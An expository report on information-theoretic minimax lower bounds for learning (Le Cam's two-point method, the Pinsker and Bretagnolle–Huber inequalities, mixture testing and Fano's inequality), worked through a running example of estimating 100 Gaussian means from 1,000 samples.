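# Lower bounds on learning accuracy from hypothesis testing: Fano's method and its relatives

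## What it means to bound the accuracy of every possible learner

In statistics and machine learning, a minimax lower bound is a theorem that every learning procedure has at least a certain expected error on at least one problem in a given class. The theorem covers even procedures that nobody has invented yet, because the limit comes from the data. If several possible truths generate nearly the same data, no computation on the data can reliably identify the right one, so any learner must sometimes be wrong by a wide margin. Fano's method, which measures how hard it is to identify one hypothesis among many, is the best-known way to make this argument precise. Its close relatives are named after the statisticians Lucien Le Cam and Patrice Assouad.

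One good algorithm is enough to show that a given accuracy is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires an argument about all algorithms at once. If an algorithm's accuracy matches the proven limit, the search for a better algorithm can stop. If the gap is large, either a better algorithm or a better proof remains to be found. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes impossibility results as benchmarks for practical methods and as a guide to where the largest improvements remain.

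### Estimators, loss and risk

Suppose a laboratory wants to know 100 quantities. It collects 1,000 samples, each containing one measurement of every quantity. Each measurement equals the true value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The learner must estimate θ, a vector of d = 100 unknown means, from these n = 1,000 samples. We will use this example throughout the report.

An estimator, or learner, is any rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown parameter or function. Averaging the data and training a neural network are both estimators. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, also let the rule use random numbers that are independent of the data, so training from a random seed qualifies. A loss function scores the guess. Here the loss is the squared error, summed over the 100 quantities. The risk of an estimator at a particular truth is its expected loss over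 the samples that the truth might have generated.

The obvious estimator is the sample mean. Averaging 1,000 measurements reduces the noise variance for each quantity from 1 to 1/1,000, so the total risk over the 100 quantities is d/n = 100/1,000 = 0.1, whatever the true means are.

No estimator is best at every truth. The simplest reason, given in Kandasamy's course slides, *Lower Bounds*, is that an estimator may ignore the data and always return the same value. Suppose an estimator answers "7" for each of the 100 quantities. If every true mean is 7, its error is zero and no estimator can beat it. If every true mean is 8, its error is 100, a thousand times that of the sample mean. Because some constant estimator has zero error at any given truth, no positive lower bound can hold for all estimators at a single truth. A lower bound must therefore be stated for a class of problems and concern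 an estimator's performance across the whole class.

The usual way to do this is to judge each estimator by its worst case. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected loss that any estimator can achieve over the class Θ:

minimax risk = min over estimators θ̂ of [ max over θ in Θ of E loss(θ, θ̂) ]

Strictly, the minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum. The estimator that always answers 7 does very badly by this standard, since its error grows without limit as the true means move away from 7. *Minimax lower bounds I* (Kim, 2018) gives a related reason to require uniform performance, which is that it rules out "super-efficient" estimators. These look unusually accurate at a few special parameter values but have larger errors at nearby ones.

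The minimax risk depends on the class Θ, and a smaller class can have a much smaller risk. If Θ contains every vector of 100 numbers, the minimax risk in the laboratory example is exactly d/n = 0.1. If the laboratory already knows that the vector of true means has length at most 0.1, answering "all zeros" has risk at most 0.01, with no data at all. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that when the length is at most ρ, the minimax risk is of the order of d/n or ρ², whichever is smaller. If instead at most k of the means differ from zero, the risk falls to the order of (k/n) log(ed/k), which for k = 5 is about 0.02 before constants. A learner that beats 0.1 in one of these ways doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it uses knowledge that the wider class leaves out.

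Even over the widest class, the minimax risk is a lower bound only on worst-case risk. The James–Stein estimator shrinks the sample mean towards zero by a factor that depends on the data, and in three or more dimensions its risk is lower than the sample mean's whatever the true means are. In the laboratory example, if all the true means are zero, its risk is 2/n = 0.002, a fiftieth of the sample mean's. The gain gets smaller as the vector of true means gets longer, and both estimators have a worst-case risk of 0.1.

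To prove that 0.1 is a lower bound, we replace the worst case with an average. Suppose θ is drawn from a prior, a known probability distribution over its possible values. The Bayes risk is the smallest average loss that any estimator can achieve under that prior. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so the Bayes risk under any prior is a lower bound on the minimax risk. Polyanskiy and Wu remark that every lower-bound technique in their book amounts to applying this inequality with a well-chosen prior.

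In the laboratory example, the Bayes risk has a closed form. Suppose each true mean is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s. The best estimator is then the posterior mean, the average of θ given the data, and its risk is sd/(1 + sn). With s = 0.001, the prior is as informative as the thousand samples together, and the Bayes risk is 0.05. With s = 1, it is 0.0999. As s grows, the Bayes risk approaches 0.1, so no estimator can have worst-case risk below 0.1. The sample mean attains this value, so the minimax risk is exactly 0.1.

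Such exact answers are rare. Even for the bias of a coin, the natural estimator is not quite minimax. Kandasamy shows that the observed frequency of heads in n flips has a worst-case squared error of 1/(4n), while an estimator that pulls the frequency slightly towards one half achieves 1/(4(√n + 1)²). For 100 flips, these errors are 0.0025 and about 0.0021. Theorists therefore usually settle for the minimax rate, an expression such as d/n that matches the minimax risk up to a constant factor.

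The same limit can be expressed as a sample complexity, which is the number of examples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability or, in the version that Polyanskiy and Wu use, a stated expected loss. In the laboratory example, reaching an expected loss of ε takes d/ε samples, which is 1,000 for a loss of 0.1 and 10,000 for a loss of 0.01.

### Error that more data cannot remove

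With enough samples, the laboratory can estimate the 100 means as accurately as it likes, but its error in predicting a new sample stays above a fixed level. Suppose it uses the mean of 1,000 samples to predict all 100 measurements of the next one. The expected squared error is 100 + 0.1. The 100 comes from noise in the new measurements, which no amount of past data helps predict. The 0.1 comes from estimating the means from 1,000 samples instead of infinitely many.

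Rigollet and Hütter's *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves that this split holds for regression in general. Let f(x) be the true average outcome at input x. The squared prediction error of any learned function equals the error of f itself plus the mean squared distance between the learned function and f. No learner can change the error of f, so statisticians often drop it and study only the distance.

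In classification, the constant part is the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best predictor that knows the true distribution. If 90 percent of the patients with a certain medical record have a disease, the best prediction for that record is "disease", which is wrong for 10 percent of them. The excess risk is a learner's expected loss minus the loss of the best predictor it is compared with. If the Bayes error is 10 percent, a classifier with a 13 percent error rate has an excess risk of three percentage points.

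A high Bayes error can even go with a low excess risk. *Minimax Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the increase in error from choosing the less likely label at an input as 2|m − 1/2|, where m is the probability there that the correct label is 1. For the patients above, the increase is 0.8, because the error rate rises from 10 to 90 percent. Where m is 1/2, the increase is zero. Such inputs raise the Bayes error as much as any input can but add nothing to the excess risk, because every learner does equally badly on them.

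Excess risk depends on what the learner is compared with. Kandasamy uses the best predictor in some fixed family, such as the best linear classifier. If the true relationship is far from linear, a learner may have almost no excess risk by this measure and still have an error far above the Bayes error. More data will not close that gap, but a richer family may.

Bayes risk is also easy to confuse with Bayes error. The Bayes risk depends on a prior over truths and, in the laboratory example, falls towards zero as samples accumulate, whereas the Bayes error involves no such prior and does not change with the number of samples. Most of the bounds that follow concern error due to finite data. Estimating the Bayes error of a real dataset is a separate problem, and a difficult one because the true distribution is unknown.

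### Measuring what the data reveal

A lower bound based on the difficulty of telling possible true distributions apart needs a measure of that difficulty. The most direct one is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time are at distance 0.1, because they give heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. No test can separate two distributions at distance 0, and some test can separate any two distributions at distance 1 without error.

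Total variation is easy to interpret and awkward to compute for many samples at once. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions P and Q, that is, the average under P of log(p/q), where p and q are their densities. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² it has a simple form:

KL = (squared distance between the means) / (2σ²)

KL divergence also adds up over independent samples, so n samples have n times the divergence of one. In the laboratory example, two candidate vectors of means whose squared distance is 0.002 have a KL divergence of 0.001 for one sample and 1 for all 1,000. Although KL is used as a distance, it is not symmetric in P and Q, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Total variation distance never exceeds the square root of KL, so a small KL divergence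 guarantees a small total variation distance. Proofs therefore often use KL for the calculations and convert to total variation at the end.

When there are many candidate truths, it is more convenient to ask how much the data reveal about which one is true than to compare them in pairs. Mutual information is how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a channel transmits a random bit perfectly, the output carries one bit of information about the input. If the channel flips the bit 10 percent of the time, the output carries about 0.53 bits, and if it flips the bit half the time, the output carries none. In this report, the input is the unknown hypothesis and the output is the dataset.

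The data-processing inequality connects these measures to learners. By this inequality, no computation can increase the information or distinguishability in the data. If a program reads a sequence of coin flips and answers yes or no, its chance of answering yes cannot differ between two coins by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of their sequences. Kandasamy explains the mutual information version by saying that one "cannot magically learn more" about a hidden variable by processing the data. The inequality does not depend on running time or memory, so the resulting limits hold "regardless of computational power" (El Gamal and Raginsky, 2026, *Information-theoretic Limits of Learning and Estimation*).

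Polyanskiy and Wu apply this fact to the laboratory example. Under the Gaussian prior with variance s, the samples carry (d/2) log(1 + sn) natural units of information about the true means. For s = 1 that is about 345 units, or 498 bits, roughly five bits per quantity. By the data-processing inequality, no estimate computed from the samples can carry more. But an estimate with expected squared error D must carry at least (d/2) log(sd/D). An error of 0.05 would need about 380 natural units, more than the samples carry. Setting the two expressions equal gives the smallest error this argument allows, D = sd/(1 + sn) = 0.0999. This is the same Bayes risk as before, obtained without working out the best estimator.

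### Origins

The oldest of these tools comes from communication theory. Robert Fano derived his inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a doctoral seminar at MIT, and included it in *Transmission of Information* (1961). He studied a receiver who must work out which message came through a noisy channel; in statistics, the unknown truth replaces the message and the learner replaces the receiver. Kim dates Le Cam's method, which compares two hypotheses, to 1973. In the same decade, Ildar Ibragimov and Rafail Hasminskii developed much of the theory of estimating functions with infinitely many parameters and brought Fano's inequality into it. Assouad's method, which splits a problem into many yes-or-no questions, followed in 1983, the year Lucien Birgé also applied minimax reasoning to estimating probability densities. By the 1990s statisticians had several similar techniques and little guidance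 on choosing among them. Yu (1997), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, compared the three methods and linked Le Cam's to Assouad's and Assouad's to Fano's. Fano's method is still in regular use. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on it for its lower bounds, and El Gamal and Raginsky use it to prove the minimax lower bounds in their chapter on learning theory, which is under consideration for the third edition of *Elements of Information Theory*.

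## Turning an estimator into a test between two hypotheses

The exact answer in the laboratory example came from a Gaussian prior, for which the best estimator has a formula. In most learning problems we can't work out the best estimator, so a proof needs a prior whose Bayes risk is easy to bound. The simplest such prior puts probability one half on each of two possible truths. The learner must then decide which of the two is correct, and an exact formula gives the smallest possible probability of error.

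### From an estimate to an answer

Let θ₀ and θ₁ be two parameter values at least 2δ apart, and suppose a fair coin decides which one generates the data. Any estimator can be turned into a test by choosing whichever of the two values is nearer to its estimate. The estimator may return any point, and it need not use the fact that only θ₀ and θ₁ are possible.

Suppose θ₀ is the true value and the estimate is less than δ from it. Since θ₀ and θ₁ are at least 2δ apart, the triangle inequality implies that the estimate is more than δ from θ₁. The estimate is therefore nearer to θ₀, and the test is correct. The same argument applies when θ₁ is the true value, so the test can be wrong only when the estimation error is at least δ. The separation has to be at least 2δ because, if the two values were only δ apart, an estimate halfway between them would be within δ of both and would give no reason to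 choose either one.

The last step goes from probabilities to expected loss. Markov's inequality states that the average of a non-negative quantity is at least t times the probability that the quantity reaches t. For the squared error and t = δ², this gives

expected squared error ≥ δ² × P(error is at least δ) ≥ δ² × P(test is wrong)

Averaging over the two truths, and using the fact that a worst case is never better than an average, gives

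minimax risk ≥ δ² × (smallest average error of any test between θ₀ and θ₁)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the estimator, so the inequality holds for all estimators. It loses some precision because Markov's inequality replaces every error above δ with δ and every error below δ with zero.

The argument also works without a distance between parameters, for example when the action is choosing a classifier. It instead requires the two distributions to be δ-separated, which Kandasamy defines to mean that any action with loss below δ on one has loss of at least δ on the other.

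### The smallest error a test can have

A test between two hypotheses amounts to a set A of datasets for which the answer is θ₁. Write P₀ and P₁ for the distributions of the whole dataset under the two truths. The test is wrong with probability P₀(A) when θ₀ is true and 1 − P₁(A) when θ₁ is true. The two errors add up to 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]. By definition, the bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV). Therefore

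average error of any test ≥ ½ × (1 − TV)

Random numbers don't help, since a randomised test is an average of fixed ones.

The test that picks whichever hypothesis gives the observed data the higher density attains this limit. Rigollet and Hütter derive its optimality from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each possible dataset, any test must be wrong under one of the hypotheses, and this test is wrong under the one with the smaller density. Its two error probabilities therefore add up to the area where the two density curves overlap, which is 1 − TV. For a single flip of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60 percent of the time, TV is 0.1. The best test answers "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails, and it is wrong 45 percent of the time on average over the two hypotheses.

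Putting the two steps together gives Le Cam's two-point method:

minimax risk ≥ (δ²/2) × (1 − TV)

The strength of the bound depends on the choice of the two points. Moving them farther apart increases δ² but makes them easier to distinguish from the data, which pushes 1 − TV toward zero. The best pair is about as far apart as the points can be while still being hard to distinguish with the available samples.

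The method is still in use. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) applies it to models in which hidden variables generate the data and the signal is weak. The KL divergence for one sample expands in powers of the signal strength, and its size depends on the lowest-order moment that differs between the two parameters. *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (2026) uses a version for absolute error with two datasets, of sizes n and m, whose KL divergences add.

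### Replacing total variation by KL

Two inequalities turn the KL divergence of the whole dataset into a limit on TV.

Pinsker's inequality: TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber inequality: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Pinsker's inequality improves on the simpler bound TV ≤ √KL by a factor of √2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality has a short proof. Let B be the integral of √(pq) for densities p and q. At each point, pq is the product of the larger and the smaller density, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives B² ≤ (1 + TV)(1 − TV). Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm in the definition of KL, gives B² ≥ e^(−KL). Together, these bounds give the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL). Since 1 + TV is at most 2, this implies 1 − TV ≥ ½e^(−KL), so every test has an average error of at least ¼e^(−KL).

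Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound on TV until KL reaches about 1.6, the threshold given in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). Above that, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous once KL reaches 2, since it then only bounds TV by 1, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1. The table compares both bounds with the exact TV for Gaussian data.

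| KL for the whole dataset | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Exact TV, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 (no information) | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 5 | above 1 (no information) | 0.997 | 0.89 |

Proofs that only need a constant probability of error, such as one quarter, tend to use Pinsker's inequality, while proofs about very small error probabilities need the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

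Neither inequality helps when KL is infinite. If a uniform distribution on an interval of length 2 is shifted by Δ, some outcomes are possible under one distribution and impossible under the other, so KL is infinite however small the shift. The overlap for n samples can still be computed directly as (1 − Δ/2)ⁿ, which is about 0.61 when Δ = 1/n. The two-point method then gives a lower bound of order 1/n on the error in locating the centre, much smaller than the 1/√n of Gaussian noise. *Attainability of Two-Point Testing Rates for Finite-Sample Location Estimation* (Compton and Valiant, 2025) notes that the midpoint between the smallest and largest samples attains that order. For such problems the paper uses the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 − B and which also has a simple rule for n independent samples.

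### How many flips separate 0.50 from 0.51

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.50 or 0.51. For one flip, the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.0002, twice the squared gap. For n flips it is about 0.0002n, and Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ 0.01√n.

After 100 flips, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, so every test has an average error of at least 45 percent. After 2,500 flips, the lower bound on the average error is 25 percent, and the best test has an average error of about 31 percent. Getting the average error down to 5 percent requires a distance of at least 0.9, and therefore at least 8,100 flips. The best test, which answers "0.51" when more than 50.5 percent of the flips are heads, needs about 27,000.

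A method that estimates the bias to within 0.005 at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the true bias, can also tell 0.50 from 0.51 with at most 5 percent error. It therefore needs at least the same 8,100 flips.

For much smaller error rates, Pinsker's inequality is the wrong tool. Its bound on TV reaches 1 at 10,000 flips, so it can never show that a test needs more than that. With Bretagnolle–Huber, a 1 percent error rate takes at least 16,000 flips and a one-in-a-million error rate at least 62,000. The actual requirements are about 54,000 and 226,000. Kandasamy derives the general formula for Gaussian data with variance σ² and a gap Δ between the two means. A test with error probability p needs at least

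n ≥ (2σ²/Δ²) × log(1/(4p))

samples, and comparing the sample mean with the midpoint between the two candidates needs only a constant factor more. With σ² = 1/4, the formula reproduces the Bretagnolle–Huber figures for the coin. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so separating 0.50 from 0.501 takes a hundred times as many flips as separating 0.50 from 0.51.

### Two points in a hundred dimensions

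In the laboratory example, σ is 1, n is 1,000 and the unknown is a vector of 100 means. Choose δ = σ/(2√n), so that the two candidate vectors are σ/√n, or about 0.032, apart. One could be the zero vector and the other a vector whose first entry is 0.032 and whose other 99 entries are zero. Then:

- The KL divergence for all 1,000 samples is n × (σ²/n)/(2σ²) = ½.
- By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most ½, so the average test error is at least ¼.
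- The minimax risk is at least δ²/4 = σ²/(16n) = 0.0000625.

The true minimax risk is 0.1, which is 1,600 times the two-point bound. A factor of 16 comes from loose steps in the method. Using the exact total variation distance and the best separation raises the bound to about 0.17σ²/n, or 0.00017, and reduces this factor to about 6. The other factor of 100 is the number of dimensions, and no refinement of the two-point argument can remove it.

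Rigollet and Hütter explain why. A learner who knows that the truth is one of two points can project the data onto the line through them and ignore every other direction. This leaves a one-dimensional problem, in which the average of the projected data has risk σ²/n = 0.001. So the Bayes risk for any two-point prior is at most 0.001, however far apart the points are. Kandasamy explains that an estimate can be wrong in many directions and a two-point test covers only one of them.

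A two-point bound can be far too low even when estimating a single number. Compton and Valiant ask when an estimator of the centre of a distribution on a line can come within logarithmic factors of the two-point bound. Some estimator does if the shape of the distribution is known and has a single peak. If the shape is known but only symmetric, the bound can be too low by an arbitrarily large factor. Their counterexample is roughly a uniform distribution with a random half of its range cut out in small pieces. Any one wrong centre is easy to rule out, because about half the samples would fall into the gaps of the distribution with that centre. But there can be so many candidate centres that some wrong ones fit every sample, and comparing only two centres does not account for this.

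For the case where the shape is unknown, they give a single algorithm that nearly attains the two-point rate for mixtures of symmetric, log-concave distributions with a common centre, a family that includes mixtures of Gaussians. They also prove that no estimator can nearly attain that rate for distributions known only to be symmetric and single-peaked.

### Testing one point against a mixture

One repair keeps the yes-or-no question but lets one of the two hypotheses include many possible parameter values. Suppose the laboratory only wants to know whether all 100 means are zero. The alternative is that the vector of means has at least a certain length, in any direction. A test must work for every such vector, so it must also work on average over any collection of them.

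Let each of the d means be +a or −a, with the signs set by independent fair coin flips, so that every mean vector has squared length da². Write P₀ for the distribution of the data when all means are zero, and Q for the average of the data distributions over the 2^d sign patterns. The argument about sets of datasets applies unchanged to P₀ and Q. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (Kim, 2026) states the result this way: a test that raises a false alarm with probability at most α misses some alternative with probability at least 1 − α − TV(P₀, Q). This bound constrains only the sum of the two error rates, so very small error rates require a sharper argument, which the paper also gives.

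To bound TV(P₀, Q), statisticians use the chi-square divergence, the average of (q/p₀ − 1)² when the data come from P₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, TV is at most half its square root. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Expanding the square shows that 1 + χ² is the average of (q/p₀)² under P₀.
2. Since q is an average over sign patterns, its square is an average over two independent patterns. For one coordinate, with signs s and s′, the average of the product of the two density ratios is exp(ss′ × na²/σ²).
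3. The two signs agree half the time and disagree half the time. Averaging over them gives ½e^x + ½e^(−x) = cosh(x), with x = na²/σ².
4. The coordinates are independent, so their contributions multiply.

The result is

1 + χ² = cosh(na²/σ²)^d

Because cosh(x) is at most e^(x²/2), the right-hand side is at most exp(dn²a⁴/(2σ⁴)). This bound stays below a constant as long as a² is no more than about σ²/(n√d). The squared length da² can therefore be as large as about √d σ²/n before any test can reliably distinguish the two hypotheses.

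In the laboratory example, √d σ²/n is 0.01, which corresponds to a = 0.01. Then 1 + χ² = cosh(0.1)^100, or about 1.65, so TV is at most about 0.40 and every test is wrong at least about 30 percent of the time on average. Most of this difficulty comes from not knowing the signs. If the laboratory knew them in advance, it would face a two-point problem with a KL divergence of 5, and the best test would be wrong less than 6 percent of the time.

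The usual KL calculation would miss this effect. KL is convex, so the divergence between the mixture and P₀ is at most the average divergence over the individual patterns, which is 5. That bound is no better than the two-point figure, and Rigollet and Hütter warn against this shortcut for the same reason. The chi-square calculation accounts for how much the patterns overlap. It also shows that the mixture's true KL divergence is at most 0.5, because KL never exceeds log(1 + χ²).

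The bound has the right order. A simple test adds up the squares of the 100 sample means and rejects the hypothesis that all the true means are zero if the total is unusually large. When they are all zero, the total averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.014. If the vector of true means has squared length 0.01, the average rises only to 0.11, and the test is wrong about 37 percent of the time. At a squared length of 0.05, it is wrong only about 7 percent of the time. Kim proves that a test of this kind is optimal up to constants. Detecting a mean of length ε takes on the order of √d/ε² samples. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives an equally simple test that still works when the alternative has an unknown covariance.

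If only k of the d means can differ from zero, the natural mixture is over which k they are. Rigollet and Hütter show that a mean vector with squared length of order (k/n) log(1 + d/k²) cannot be reliably distinguished from zero in this case. For k = 5, that squared length is about 0.008, ignoring constants.

Both hypotheses can also be mixtures. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) uses two priors whose supports are at least 2ε apart in the quantity of interest, here a measure of a distribution's randomness. The reduction to a test is the same as for two points. Mixtures can show that learning is very slow, as when estimating the average absolute value of m unknown means from one unit-variance measurement of each. Rigollet and Hütter construct two priors that agree in many of their moments, so the data look almost the same under both, although the average absolute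 values differ. They conclude that the worst-case squared error falls no faster than 1/log m, so going from a thousand means to a million only halves the bound.

The detection bound also limits estimation of the whole vector. If an estimator always came within 0.05 of the true vector, the laboratory could detect every vector of length 0.1 by answering "zero" only when the estimate had length below 0.05. Since every test is wrong at least 30 percent of the time at that length, the minimax risk is at least 0.05² × 0.3 = 0.00075. That is twelve times the two-point bound but still more than a hundred times too small.

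The mixture gives a factor of order √d, but the correct factor is d. The gap remains because detecting a vector takes fewer samples than estimating it. With 1,000 samples, the laboratory can barely detect a vector of squared length 0.01, but it needs 10,000 to estimate the vector to within a squared error of 0.01. A proof that reaches d/n must therefore use a test among more than two hypotheses.

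## Many hypotheses: Fano's inequality

To reach the rate d/n, a proof needs candidate truths that differ in many directions at once. The reduction to a test works as before, now with M candidates that are pairwise at least 2δ apart:

minimax risk ≥ δ² × (smallest average error of any test among the M candidates)

With two candidates, total variation gave this smallest error exactly. With M equally likely candidates, the best test still picks the one that gives the data the highest density, but its error probability depends on the maximum of M density curves, and M will be about 10³⁰ in the laboratory example. Fano's inequality avoids this calculation by bounding the error using a single number, the mutual information between the data and the true candidate.

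### The inequality in its exact and usual forms

Let V be the index of the true candidate, uniform over 1 to M, let V̂ be the test's answer, and let p be the probability that V̂ differs from V. Fano's inequality uses entropy, the average of minus the log-probability of the outcome, to measure uncertainty. A uniform choice among M items has entropy log M. In base 2, this is about the number of binary digits needed to label the items, which is the standard interpretation given in *Lecture Notes for Statistics 311/Electrical Engineering 377* (Duchi, 2016).

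The conditional entropy H(V | V̂) is the uncertainty about V that remains, on average, after seeing the answer. The mutual information I(V; V̂) is log M minus this remainder. The binary entropy h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether an event of probability p occurs, and it never exceeds log 2. In its exact form, Fano's inequality is

H(V | V̂) ≤ h(p) + p log(M − 1)

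Replacing h(p) by log 2 and M − 1 by M, and then solving for p, gives the usual form:

p ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + log 2) / log M

Identifying one of M candidates takes log M units of information. If M is large and the answer carries only half that much, the test must be wrong at least about half the time. The table shows both forms of the inequality when the information is half of log M.

| Number of candidates M | Information | Usual form: error at least | Exact form: error at least |
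|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 bits | no information | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1,024 | 5 bits | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 50 bits | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With only two candidates, the usual form never gives a positive bound, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend the exact form in that case. For large M, the simplification barely weakens the bound.

### The proof

The proof introduces an error indicator E, which equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. It splits the uncertainty about V into the uncertainty about E and the uncertainty about V that remains once E is known.

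1. H(V | V̂) = H(V, E | V̂). Anyone who knows V and V̂ also knows E, so including E adds no uncertainty.
2. H(V, E | V̂) = H(E | V̂) + H(V | V̂, E). This is the chain rule: the uncertainty about a pair equals the uncertainty about one member plus what remains about the other once the first is known.
3. H(E | V̂) ≤ H(E) = h(p). On average, seeing the answer cannot increase the uncertainty about whether it is right.
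4. H(V | V̂, E) = p × H(V | V̂, E = 1). If the answer is right, V equals V̂ and no uncertainty remains, so only the wrong answers contribute.
5. H(V | V̂, E = 1) ≤ log(M − 1). If the answer is wrong, V is one of the other M − 1 candidates, and a uniform distribution over them has the largest possible entropy.

Adding the bounds from steps 3 to 5 gives the exact form. The argument does not depend on how the test computes V̂, so it holds for every test.

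Only steps 3 and 5 can introduce slack. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model choosing among candidate answers and writes the slack from each step as an explicit term. Step 3 is tight if the error rate is the same for every answer the test might give. Step 5 is tight if, after a wrong answer, the truth is equally likely to be any of the other candidates. When both conditions hold, the exact form is an equality.

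An example from Scarlett and Cevher shows how large the loss can be. If the data consist of k yes-or-no observations, they carry at most k bits, so the error is at least 1 − (k + 1)/log₂ M. With 1,024 candidates and five observations, this bound is 40 percent. Five observations have only 32 possible outcomes, so a test can be right for at most 32 of the 1,024 candidates, and even the best test is wrong about 97 percent of the time. Almost all of the loss comes from step 5. If the observations split the candidates into 32 equal groups, a wrong answer leaves only 31 other candidates that could be true, whereas step 5 allows for all 1,023.

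No bound based on information alone could come close to 97 percent here. Data that reveal the true candidate half the time and nothing otherwise also carry five bits, but the best test is then wrong just under half the time, and Fano's inequality has to hold for both kinds of data.

For the same reason, the inequality works in only one direction. A low error rate requires a lot of information, but a high error rate does not imply that the answer carries little. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* uses the bound to infer low information from a high error rate. The test with 32 groups is a counterexample because its answers are wrong 97 percent of the time and still carry five bits.

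### Bounding the information

To use the inequality we need an upper bound on I(V; V̂) that holds for every learner. Three facts usually provide one.

**The data-processing inequality removes the learner from the bound.** Let X be the whole dataset. Then I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; X), and the right-hand side depends only on the candidates and the data.

**Independence lets the information add up.** If the samples X₁, …, Xₙ are independent given V, then

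I(V; X) ≤ I(V; X₁) + … + I(V; Xₙ)

The mutual information is the entropy of the data minus their entropy given V. The samples are independent given V, so their conditional entropies add. Without conditioning on V, the samples may be dependent, so their joint entropy is at most the sum of their separate entropies.

Fano's inequality applies directly to group testing in medical screening, where a laboratory pools material from several people and tests each pool once. A pool should test positive if it includes at least one infected person. Suppose exactly 10 of 1,000 people are infected and the laboratory fixes the pools in advance. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of infected people, so identifying the right one takes 77.8 bits. Each test result carries at most one bit. Fano's inequality shows that identifying the set with at most 5 percent error takes at least 73 tests, however the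 laboratory chooses the pools and analyses the results. If each result is wrong 10 percent of the time, a test carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to 138.

The sum over samples overstates the information when each sample is very informative. In the laboratory example with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each mean, one sample carries about 35 natural units, so the sum for 1,000 samples is about 35,000. The true total is 345, because later samples mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed. With a prior variance of 0.001, the sum is 50 and the true total is 35. A good proof therefore uses candidates so close together that one sample reveals little about which is true.

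**KL divergence to a fixed reference gives a number.** Let P_v be the distribution of the data under candidate v, and let P̄ be the average of these distributions over all candidates. For any distribution Q,

average over v of KL(P_v, Q) = I(V; X) + KL(P̄, Q)

KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the information for every choice of Q. The bound is exact when Q is P̄, but P̄ is a mixture of M distributions, and KL divergences to it rarely have a closed form. *Fano's method* (Kandasamy, Shimizu and Chen, 2023) instead averages the KL divergence over all pairs of candidates. This average is larger than the information, but it is easy to compute because each divergence compares two simple distributions. Scarlett and Cevher find that using a well-chosen Q is usually slightly simpler than working with pairs.

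### The laboratory example in full

We choose the laboratory's candidates from a ball of radius 4δ around some centre, adding points one at a time, each at least 2δ from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point of the ball is then within 2δ of a chosen point, so balls of radius 2δ around the chosen points cover it. The large ball has 2^d times the volume of a small one, so there are at least 2^d chosen points. For d = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. This construction is enough to obtain the rate.

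For the reference Q, use the distribution of the data when the vector of means is at the centre of the ball. The calculation has five steps:

1. Each candidate is at most 4δ from the centre, so its KL divergence from Q for one sample is at most (4δ)²/(2σ²) = 8δ²/σ².
2. KL adds up over independent samples, so for all n of them the information is at most 8nδ²/σ².
3. Since log M is at least d log 2, Fano's inequality gives an error probability of at least 1 − (8nδ²/σ² + log 2)/(d log 2).
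4. This lower bound equals 1/2 when δ² = (d − 2)(log 2)σ²/(16n).
5. The minimax risk is at least δ² times 1/2, so

minimax risk ≥ (d − 2)(log 2)σ²/(32n)

For the laboratory, this is about 0.0021. The candidates are at least 0.13 apart and all lie within 0.26 of the centre. Identifying the right one takes 100 bits, and the thousand samples provide at most 49, so the test is wrong with probability at least 1 − (49 + 1)/100 = 1/2. Choosing δ to make this probability 1/2 is nearly optimal. A larger δ would increase the loss from each mistake but make mistakes less frequent, and optimising this trade-off changes the bound by less than a tenth of a percent.

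The bound is 34 times the two-point bound of 0.0000625 and almost three times the 0.00075 from the mixture argument. More importantly, it grows with the dimension at the right rate. Throughout the table, n = 1,000 and σ = 1.

| Dimension d | Two-point bound | Fano bound | True minimax risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000625 | 0.00017 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0000625 | 0.0021 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000625 | 0.022 | 1 |
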